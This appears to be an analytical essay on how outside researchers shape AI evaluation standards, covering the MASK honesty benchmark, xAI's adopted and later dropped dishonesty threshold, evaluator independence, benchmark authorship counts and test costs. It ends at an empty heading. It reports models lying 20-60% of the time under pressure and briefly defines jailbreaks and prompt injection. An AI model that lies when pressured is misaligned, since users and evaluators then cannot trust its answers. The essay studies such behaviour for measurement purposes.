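# How researchers outside frontier AI companies shape evaluation standards

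## Background: who sets the standards for testing AI

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. They test their models before release, and so do many outside researchers, including university groups, non-profits, testing firms, government institutes and the occasional individual. These outside researchers also write many of the tests that the developers run. Test results now inform decisions about whether a model goes on sale and with which safeguards, so the people who decide what to test and how to score it have some influence over those decisions.

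### One test, taken apart

An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. People use these terms loosely, though. *Best Practice* (2026) calls a single test of this sort an "evaluation" and notes the rival usage in a footnote. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

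*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure whether a model lies, as distinct from whether it is wrong. The researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company. As an invented example, suppose a tester asks a model plainly whether a certain medicine can damage the liver, and it says yes. The tester then tells the model to play a salesman for the manufacturer, desperate for the next order, and a customer asks the same question. If the model now says no, it has contradicted its own stated belief, and the answer scores as a lie. If it still says yes, the answer scores as honest, and if it refuses or answers vaguely, as evasive. The score doesn't depend on whether the medicine really harms the liver, so a model that is sincerely mistaken and repeats the mistake under pressure counts as honest.

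The test dataset is a collection of such items, and the headline number is the share of lies. According to a forum summary also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the team tried 30 widely used models, which lied 20 to 60% of the time under pressure, and the more capable ones were not more honest. (Those were the models of early 2025.)

### Habit, agreement and law

An evaluation standard is a method of testing or reporting that many parties follow. Most of the important ones in AI seem to have started as habits, without a vote. One developer reports a score, its rivals report theirs for comparison, and after a while a release without that score looks odd. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) includes this collective adoption in its definition of a benchmark, which is "typically chosen by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing models.

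Other standards come from explicit agreement. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it as including questions about the circumstances of a test and about conflicts of interest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators on choosing an existing test, running it, and elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. ISO and IEC are the formal standards organisations, and NIST, the American measurement agency, plans to write a first draft of a testing standard and hand it over to them. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* says the agency then expects no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation.

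Eriksson and colleagues list the places where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks, including the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems and the decision about which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice for such models requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects what the test was meant to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

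These formal texts mostly describe a good test without naming one, and NIST does not expect its draft to prescribe particular methods either. Somebody still has to choose the test, and the obvious choice is one that everybody already knows. So habit probably has a strong influence on the standard, even where an agreement or a law exists.

### Four degrees of adoption

A benchmark can be well known among academics without affecting any model release. Adoption can be divided into four degrees, and MASK is a good test case for them because its record is so uneven.

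1. *Other researchers use it.* MASK has reached this point. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a participant in a short AI safety course describes a project to re-run the test on newer models.
2. *Developers report it.* Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card or model card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers honesty with a version of MASK that xAI modified, which makes it hard to compare the score with anyone else's. The author of the replication project found that only a few of the newer frontier models came with a MASK result at all, so this never became an industry habit.
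3. *A developer uses it in a release decision.* xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made MASK a condition of deployment: the model had to be dishonest less than half the time. A document of this type, in which a developer sets out which test results call for which safeguards, is a safety framework.
4. *A formal standard or a law incorporates it.* MASK does not appear to have got this far. The nearest it came was xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which kept the MASK condition and which xAI presented as complying with California's frontier AI law. But the choice of test was xAI's.

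The third degree proved fragile in practice, though on paper it looks like a success for the outsiders who built the test. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI announced within a week or so that it had released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose own model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said the result did not raise serious concerns because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. By the following summer, xAI had dropped the condition. The loss-of-control section of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) refers to "a set of benchmarks" but gives no pass mark.

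xAI's ceiling of 50% is near the top of the range that the MASK team had found across 30 models, so a fairly ordinary model of early 2025 could have met it, assuming xAI counted lies in the same way. Outsiders wrote the test, but xAI chose the threshold and was free to drop both. The blog post also contains a more basic complaint, that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI that pursues harmful goals its makers never intended. If that is right, a test can rank quite high on the four-degree scale and still be the wrong test for the job, because the scale measures only influence.

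### Who the outsiders are

First-party evaluation is testing by the developer itself, and third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else. Third-party evaluators have little in common.

Academics publish benchmarks and criticise other people's. Non-profit evaluators specialise. SecureBio, for example, tests what models know about biology, and METR tests AI systems that act on their own. Commercial evaluators sell testing or related services. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and Anthropic reports its Mythos 5 model's score on it. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute can draw on national-security expertise that the others lack. Unaffiliated researchers also contribute, including the one who wrote the MASK replication. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom gave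 NPR an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

Researchers outside a frontier AI company may still depend on it for resources. Frontier developers offer free credits for safety research, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Suppose a university team uses such credits to test a company's models. Even if nobody at the company tells the team what to find, the team knows when it decides what to publish that the company can stop the credits. Adan and colleagues ask whether a provider can withdraw an evaluator's resources at will. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, and provider credits as only partly so. By that reasoning, the form of the support matters as well as its source. A fixed grant that the developer could not withdraw would leave the team freer than credits would, though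 the team might still hope for another grant.

METR is a different sort of borderline case. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one of its reports that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing power. It takes no other payment from them or their employees and keeps control of its research methods. But it shares a research centre with some staff of AI developers, and some of the people on the project the report covered had close personal relationships with company employees. METR is still separate from OpenAI, and a rule strict enough to exclude it would also exclude a large share of the people who know how to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, made a similar point to NPR, that people with the necessary expertise will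 usually have had some contact with the companies.

Outside researchers can contribute many questions to a test without having any say over the standard. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. They distinguish authority over content (the tasks, data and languages) from authority over the framework (what counts as harm, which metrics apply and how to analyse the results).

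### The case for letting outsiders in

The usual argument for outside evaluation starts from a conflict of interest. A developer wants to release its model quickly and ahead of its rivals, but it also has to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. This can go wrong even when no one is dishonest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a talk that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*). Better technology does not remove this conflict. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares it to a company auditing its own accounts, and notes that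 however good the self-test is, a reader will wonder about the tests the company did not run.

Even if developers had no commercial interests, they would still lack some of the expertise that testing requires. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus takes a virologist, for example, and no company employs experts in every subject. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends outside assessors particularly for highly specialised or classified subjects. Brundage and colleagues add that an assessor who works with several companies can spot patterns and pass on good practice in a way that no single company can.

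Another reason for outside testing is public trust. Buyers, insurers and regulators cannot inspect a model themselves, so they must rely on someone else's assessment, and they have reason to discount the seller's. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* attributes the legitimacy of third-party tests to their independence. This argument builds on the one about conflicts of interest, so it too holds only if the outsiders are independent and appear so, which is why METR's disclosures matter.

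If all of this is true, outsiders should test models, but it does not quite follow that they should set the standards. Financial auditors, for example, apply accounting rules that other people wrote. Even when outsiders run the tests, the conflict of interest returns if the developer picks both the test and the pass mark, as xAI's 50% ceiling illustrates. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has preselected. This is a good reason for developers not to set the standards alone, but it leaves open who should set them. Governments have the authority, but according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* they rarely have the expertise to design the criteria.

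### Objections

Developers reply that outsiders know less about their systems. The Frontier Model Forum holds that third-party assessments complement internal ones but cannot replace them, because internal teams know their own systems in depth. This is surely right to a point, and the AI Security Institute itself asks for regular technical discussions with company staff before and during its tests. But developers are partly responsible for the gap in knowledge, since outsiders often see only a model's outputs and the companies decide who sees more. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to include them in setting standards, but a much weaker reason to exclude others.

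A harder objection to answer is that outside tests vary in quality. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous work and that a lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The second point is a somewhat circular reason for caution about outside researchers, since they are trying to write those standards. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks, which included models that had seen the test questions in training, tests that do not measure what their names suggest, and developers who game the scores. These problems also affect in-house tests, so they are hardly a reason to favour the developers, but they limit what anyone can claim. After its first year of work, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an independent test to certify a system as safe. In autumn 2026, both AI companies and outside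 evaluators told NPR that evaluation still could not guarantee that systems behave as people intend. Outside tests provide evidence, sometimes the best available, but it would be a mistake to treat them as certification.

Giving more groups access to an unreleased model creates more places from which trade secrets or dangerous knowledge can leak, and an evaluator who removes the model's safeguards for testing may end up with something more dangerous than the original. The AI Security Institute accepts that these risks exist. It splits its staff into groups that see only what they need, gives companies and testing exercises code names, and hires people to try to break into its systems. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies in general already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers on carefully controlled terms. The risk therefore looks manageable,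 but managing it takes resources that a government institute has and most small university groups lack. Strict security conditions would therefore tend to limit outside evaluation to a few large organizations.

Outside researchers also have their own interests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists financial, political and ideological conflicts. Disclosure and recusal can deal with the financial ones, but the other two are harder to detect. Philanthropy has funded much of the work so far, but unpredictably. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund instead. This would make evaluators less dependent on money from the company whose model they are assessing, though they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

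## Publication counts: who writes the benchmarks that others use

If most evaluation standards start as habits, counting should help show whose tests became the habits. Several research teams have recorded from published papers which datasets people use, who created them and how many citations they have. (These studies often use "dataset" and "benchmark" interchangeably.) A count can cover thousands of papers, so it depends less on the choice of a striking example than a case history does. But it mostly measures use by other researchers, which is only the first of the four degrees of adoption.

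### A few datasets from a few institutions

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, by Koch and colleagues (2021), was an early count of this sort. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), its main finding was that a few high-profile organisations had introduced a large share of the widely used datasets, and that the imbalance had grown over time. Natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots, was an exception, with researchers introducing and using more new, task-specific benchmarks than average.

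*DataFinder* (2023), a paper about recommending datasets to researchers, reports that in every field, more than half of the papers that used any public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same one, KITTI. Use is therefore concentrated, but the creation of datasets may not be, since a field's five most popular could come from five unrelated universities.

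Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 computer vision and NLP benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so a typical benchmark had few users or none. Among datasets that first appeared in the repository in 2018, roughly the most popular fifth accounted for as many papers as all the others combined.

They also looked at who had written the datasets, and here it is easy to misquote them. They report that 82.5% had a first or last author at a university or public body, and 27.5% had one at a company. That sounds like a finding that academics write the popular benchmarks. But the percentages describe a sample of 40 datasets, 20 of them heavily used and 20 hardly used at all, so they don't describe popular datasets in particular. (They add up to more than 100% because a dataset with a professor at one end of the author list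 and a company researcher at the other counts twice.)

Ten of the 20 popular datasets in the sample had a first or last author at a top university or a leading AI company, compared with four of the 20 unpopular ones. This is at most evidence that prestige helps, because the comparison was one of seven in an exploratory analysis and grouped universities with companies. Other differences had less to do with prestige. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones came with a public leaderboard, which a fairly modest research group can set up.

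### How much comes from companies

In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 100 papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, and sorted them by their authors' employers. They counted a paper as industry if at least one author worked at a for-profit company. By that rule, 44 papers were from industry, 50 were academic and 6 came from non-profits. Sixteen of the industry papers introduced a new dataset, compared with ten of the academic ones.

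Aitken and colleagues then applied the same rule to the works that the 100 papers relied on most. Among these works, most of the datasets published in 2022 had an industry author. They compare this with industry's 13.3% share of everything in the field's main archive for that year. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the archive also holds papers from many smaller venues. At the conference itself, industry's share was already 44%, not far below a majority.

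The figure has other limits as a measure of who writes benchmarks. Aitken and colleagues included datasets used to train models as well as those used to test them. They defined "industry" as any profit-making firm, so a small testing company would count alongside Google. But they counted a professor with a large corporate grant as academic, so they describe their estimate as a lower bound on industry's presence. They also say that heavy use of industry's products does not prove that companies have captured the field.

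Their result looks hard to square with the 82.5% of academic datasets in the earlier sample, but much of the difference may lie in the rules. Suppose a doctoral student writes a dataset under a professor's supervision, with one company researcher in the middle of the author list. By Ott and colleagues' rule the dataset is academic, and by Aitken and colleagues' rule it is industrial. There may be no good answer to "academia or industry?" for joint work, and joint work matters a lot here. Ott and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 popular benchmarks by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who found that long-standing partnerships between American or Asian universities and technology giants dominated the record scores. (That finding concerns who did best on the tests, not who wrote them.)

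### Thirty-one safety benchmarks

Those counts cover machine learning in general. For *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for every safety benchmark published between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 1 November 2024 on three subjects: prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). They found 31 and, for comparison, collected 382 other papers on the same subjects.

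Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code, with a limit of four hours, and the team kept the better result. Only 39% of all 31 papers, including those that released no code, had code that worked without modification. The reported percentages work out to 12 benchmarks that ran as supplied, nine that ran after repairs, three that did not run and seven that had no public code to try. Even so, the benchmark authors were more open than their colleagues, with public repositories for 87% of their papers against 44% of the comparison papers.

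Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems with library versions after OpenAI changed how programs call its models. One of the two testers rewrote the calls using OpenAI's official guide, and the other worked around the failures. Both got the code running, but teams that repair a benchmark differently may run slightly different tests without realizing it, which matters to anyone comparing their scores. The failures also show a small, practical way in which outside tests depend on a developer, which can break them unintentionally.

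Chu and colleagues then asked what the more influential benchmarks had in common. They measured influence mainly by citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. The clearest pattern was that papers tended to be cited more when their most prominent author had a higher h-index (an author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). The rank correlation between that author's h-index and citations per day was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

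Benchmarks with runnable code also drew significantly more citations than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), but benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not. Automated scores for code style, complexity and errors had no significant correlation with citations, and neither did the frequency of maintenance. This seems fairly natural, since a researcher can tell within an afternoon whether a benchmark runs and has little reason to care whether its code is elegant.

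They found little evidence that affiliation affected citations. Company involvement made no significant difference (p = 0.834, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about five times in six), and neither did region of the world (p = 0.152). An exploratory regression gave no sign that a higher university ranking helped, but it had eight predictors for 31 papers, and the team puts no weight on it. With only 31 papers, the study could also have missed a moderate advantage, so it does not show that affiliation is irrelevant. Most of the 42 safety researchers who answered the team's survey believed that an author's institution and location affect how much attention the work gets.

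### Whether prominence causes adoption

The 0.71 correlation could have several explanations. Having a famous co-author may help a benchmark get adopted. Robert Merton described a similar mechanism in 1968, the Matthew effect, in which scientists who already have a reputation get more attention for the same work. But prominent researchers may also write better benchmarks, choose subjects that are about to become important, or have the staff to answer users' questions. Any of these other explanations would produce the correlation even if nobody looked at the names on the paper.

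The causation could also run backwards, since a successful benchmark adds to its author's reputation. This effect must be small for the h-index, because a single paper can raise it by at most one. It is a more serious problem for Chu and colleagues' other measure of prominence, an author's total citations, because one very popular paper can add greatly to the total.

Separating these explanations would require comparing benchmarks of equal quality whose authors differ in fame. Chu and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure scientific quality at scale, and they claim only a correlation. Four of their survey respondents also suggested that blog posts from major laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic can make a benchmark much more visible, an effect the statistics leave out. If so, some benchmarks may gain citations because a major laboratory mentioned them.

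### Citations and developers' own reports

A citation is weak evidence of use, even among academics. People also cite a benchmark to give background, criticise it or explain why they built another. Ott and colleagues examined 365 papers that cited one of 20 benchmark datasets and found that only a small fraction reported any result on the benchmark. GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark code they like, are an alternative measure, but they correlated only moderately with citations in the safety sample (0.47).

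Citation counts measure adoption by developers even less well. A company can run a test for months before a release without publishing a paper that cites it. If the company reports the score in a system card, a citation database may not include the card. Citation counts also give every paper the same weight, so a student project counts as much as a developer's decision to make a test a condition of release. xAI made the honesty benchmark MASK such a condition and later dropped it, but both decisions would have had little effect on MASK's citation count.

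Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, come much closer to what developers do. Two of them work at the company Mercor and two at Copenhagen Business School, and they study whether benchmarks resemble work inside organisations. They collected 267 launch posts, system cards, model cards and technical reports for the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, from January 2023 to October 2026. They listed every benchmark in these documents and kept the 166 that at least two of the five developers had reported.

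Barres and colleagues did not record who wrote the 166 benchmarks, and we can't assume that outsiders did. The wider collection they belong to includes SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI researchers wrote. The sampling rules also favour outside tests, because they exclude internal evaluations with no public description, and a test that a developer keeps to itself cannot appear in a rival's report. A count based on authorship would therefore probably overstate outsiders' share of the testing that developers do.

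Barres and colleagues also collected 321 benchmark papers that six top conferences had recognised between 2023 and 2026 with an award or a prominent place in the programme. Only 13 of these benchmarks appeared in either of the study's other two lists, one of 166 benchmarks from developers' documents and one of 106 from two public indices, run by Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. By contrast, the published totals imply that 58 of the 106 indexed benchmarks are also among the 166.

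Some of the 321 were too new to have reached a model card, and a benchmark that only one developer reported would not count. Even so, 13 is very low, which suggests that the academic honours system and the developers choose by different criteria. It is less clear whether the indices follow the developers or the reverse. Index compilers may pick up tests that developers already report, or developers may report tests because the indices rank them on the results.

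### The argument from power

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) treat the concentration of authorship as a political issue. High scores on well-known benchmarks bring prestige, investment and public trust, so researchers work towards them. The people who define these benchmarks therefore have a large say in what counts as progress, and they build their own priorities and blind spots into that definition. Competing for the top scores is also expensive, and the rewards increasingly go to well-funded industry laboratories.

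Branford and Kraft take their framework from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary practices can systematically disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. If most questions in a popular benchmark of world knowledge are about Western countries, for example, a developer who wants a better score has little reason to pay for data about anywhere else. Similarly, the field may regard even excellent work on a language with few speakers as a sideline. Branford and Kraft do not accuse individual researchers of bad faith, but they hold powerful laboratories more responsible because those laboratories could change more.

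They base the claim about authorship on Koch and colleagues and on a 2025 study in which Kraft and two co-authors examined 20 question-answering datasets. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones, and several of the 20 had disproportionately many questions about men and about Western places.

The counts partly support this, since use is concentrated in a few datasets and well-known institutions wrote more than their share of the popular ones. Koch and colleagues' exception for NLP fits less well, and it matters because most of the current argument is about language models. The lack of any significant effect of region or industry among the 31 safety benchmarks also fits less well, although that sample is small and the study measured citations.

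A bigger difficulty is that "elite" does not necessarily mean "industry". Branford and Kraft describe the creators of influential benchmarks as a few elite institutions, but the "powerful players" to whom they assign most responsibility are industry laboratories. Many elite institutions are universities. A famous university group is an outsider compared with OpenAI but an insider compared with a small laboratory in a poorer country. The evidence for concentration is therefore compatible with outsiders having considerable influence over benchmarks, provided that a fairly small and privileged group of them has most of that influence.

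A count of authors also cannot show that benchmarks embody their authors' priorities. Showing that requires reading the questions, as Kraft and her co-authors did for 20 datasets. They found a Western slant, which is the right sort of evidence but does not establish the cause. The slant could come from the dataset authors' outlook, or from English-language web text being plentiful and easy to collect. Comparing these datasets with ones that other institutions wrote on the same subjects would help to distinguish the two explanations.

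Branford and Kraft answer the objection that anybody is free to publish a benchmark by saying that few benchmarks become shared standards, and the figure of 13 out of 321 supports this. But it also implies that power lies less with the people who write tests than with those who select, promote or pay for them, whom a list of authors does not reveal. Their own example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write and OpenAI paid for. The two kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. A count of authors would have credited the benchmark to Epoch AI.

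## Surveys and cost figures: computing power

Much of the cost of running a test is for computing power, or compute. Researchers outside AI companies may want compute either to train models or to test them. Training a frontier model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, while testing one that somebody else has trained can cost anything from a few dollars to tens of thousands. A university group that could never build such a model may therefore still be able to evaluate it. People often combine these two needs when they speak of one "compute gap" between AI companies and everyone else.

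### Compute for training

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. Academic groups produced around 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced about 81%.

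In 2024, the latest year available, industry produced nearly 90% of notable models, and Epoch AI found none from academia. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an essay for the Computing Community Consortium, cites both figures. Both cover notable models of all sizes, so the difference between 81% and 90% does not show a nine-point rise.

Money is only part of the explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a shortage of engineers who can run big clusters, and many companies' cheap access to their own or a partner's data centres. Academics also have more varied interests, many of which do not require a large model.

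Computing power doesn't matter much for most evaluation. It matters more for questions about why a model behaves as it does, because the cleanest way to answer them is to train the model again with one thing changed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a vision model from 2021. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

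A few evaluations require researchers to train models. To score one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, a researcher has to train it 80 times, for 12 hours each time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a blog post that collects many such figures, estimates the total cost at about $2,400.

### Surveys of researchers

Two surveys asked researchers what hardware they had, but both are now out of date. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports responses collected in July 2021, before ChatGPT. Of the 312 respondents, 229 estimated how many GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) were available to them or to each researcher in their group. About 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each, and together accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey.

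Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between industry and academia in pairwise comparisons, although researchers at large companies reported more GPUs. The extreme inequality came from a few outliers. This suggests that even in 2021 the important gap was between a handful of very well-equipped groups and everyone else, including many people at companies.

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only academics and got 50 responses from 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Allen and Taufer still relied on these figures in November 2026, which suggests that researchers rarely collect such data.

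Neither sample is representative. Lee and colleagues wrote to the members of the main NLP association and advertised on Twitter, and heard from nobody in Africa. Khandelwal and colleagues used word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% of their respondents were PhD students, who may not know how much computing power their supervisors could obtain. People who are short of GPUs have more reason to answer a survey about GPUs, which would exaggerate the shortage. But people who left the field because they lacked equipment were probably not on the mailing lists, which would understate it. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

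These surveys are also limited as evidence about evaluation because they count GPUs. A researcher who tests a commercial model needs money for usage fees but few or no GPUs, because the model runs on the developer's machines. Someone with four GPUs and a $20,000 grant for fees is therefore better placed to test a frontier model than someone with 100 GPUs and no grant.

### What a test costs

Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text, with one price for the input a model reads and a higher one for the output it writes. The basic formula is:

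cost = tasks × repetitions × (input tokens per task × input price + output tokens per task × output price)

*DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools), has 203 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 44,100 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens on an average task. At its list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a task costs about 67 cents. One pass through all 203 tasks costs about $135, and eight passes cost about $1,080. In November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog. With the same number of tokens, a pass would cost about $108.

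For longer tasks, the basic formula can be badly wrong. At each step, an agent's software usually sends the model the whole record of the work so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about five million tokens over 100 steps, although the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. Developers therefore store the repeated part in a cache and charge much less for reading it again. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, Claude Opus 5.5 read about 2.5 million input tokens per attempt, nearly all of them from the cache. Each attempt cost $1.56, but would have cost about $10 at the full input price. An accurate estimate requires applying the formula to each type of token separately and adding up the results.

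The price of a test also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during the test. In *ShellBench* (2026), an average run with GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 in one harness and $1.94 in another.

The table compares four tests of GPT-6 Astra. One is the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose costs Willison reproduces. Another is FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 math problems that were unsolved in August 2026, which Epoch AI describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The most expensive is a set of long engineering tasks from the company Mercor. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues gave these tasks to 14 models in *OWE-Bench* (2026).

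| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What the figure covers | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|
| *DISCERN* | 203 tasks, one attempt each | about $135 |
| Artificial Analysis's index | the whole index, at maximum effort | $5,324 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 problems, one attempt each, pre-release version | about $20,000 |
| OWE-Bench | 26 tasks, eight attempts each | about $48,800 |

A student could afford the cheapest of these, but most university departments would struggle to afford the most expensive. All 14 models together cost about $216,000 at the list prices Cole and colleagues report.

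### The price of precision

Those figures buy a score, but the score is uncertain. Suppose a model has a probability p of passing each of n independent tasks. The result on a single task has a variance of p(1−p), and averaging over n tasks divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is the square root of that:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

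If the model passes half the time, 100 tasks give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 10 points either way. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points and the margin about 5. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from 100 tasks to 400 would cost an extra $200 at *DISCERN*'s price per task and an extra $70,000 at OWE-Bench's price per attempt with the same model.

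The tasks have to be independent, and repeating the same ones is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Cole and colleagues ran each model 208 times, with eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, yet the 95% interval for the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was still 46.2% to 63.0%. Its score varied far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task, so a ninth attempt at each would hardly have narrowed the interval. Halving the interval would take about 104 tasks, which means writing about 78 more. Mercor hired experts to write its tasks and accepted 26 out of roughly 400 that had passed automated checks. For a test like this, getting new tasks may be harder than paying for tokens.

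Repeating a test also helps show whether a model succeeds reliably. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, the blog post on evaluation costs reports that performance could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with real customers would presumably want the second number, which costs eight times as much to measure. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would have cost around $320,000.

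Researchers have cut the computation needed for older benchmarks of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. One team reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. These reductions don't contradict the square-root rule, because the methods use results from models that have already taken the full test to pick the most informative questions. The savings for agents are much smaller, at best a factor of about 3.5. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run can save money and still sample the wrong groups of tasks.

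### Costs at the frontier

Whether evaluation is getting cheaper depends on the model being evaluated. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, but the price of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of three to 18 a year.

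The price of computation can fall while the cost of setting a record rises, because the best models use many more tokens. If the price of a given amount of computation falls to a tenth while a new record takes 100 times as much computation, the record costs ten times as much. The range of three to 18 is wide partly because there were only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, and extending it to 2026 would be rash. For SWE-bench Verified, the average cost across all models stayed roughly flat, although a few models cost thousands of dollars.

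There were several cuts in list prices in autumn 2026, but list prices are a poor predictor of what a test costs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same basic input and output prices, yet running Artificial Analysis's index cost $5,324 with Astra and $13,129 with Fable.

An outsider who is content to study last year's models will therefore find it cheaper every year. Unfortunately, release decisions concern the newest ones.

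A larger budget can also change the result. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI allowed each model one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, and Astra solved three more problems. Every solution to those three problems cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

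These extra attempts were unsystematic, and Epoch AI says the official score is still 3%. But a poorer evaluator with the same model and problems could easily have reported zero, since the two solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247. Such an error is worrying in a test of dangerous abilities, where a model may look safe only because the evaluator ran out of money. The time limit can also change rankings. Cole and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but worse at the full time limit.

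Developers could help outside researchers by disclosing how many attempts and how much computation their results took. Adamczewski and Bloom complain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of AI solving open problems frequently omit these figures. Without them, an outsider who fails to reproduce a result can't tell whether the claim was exaggerated or their own computing budget was too small.

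### Help with the bill

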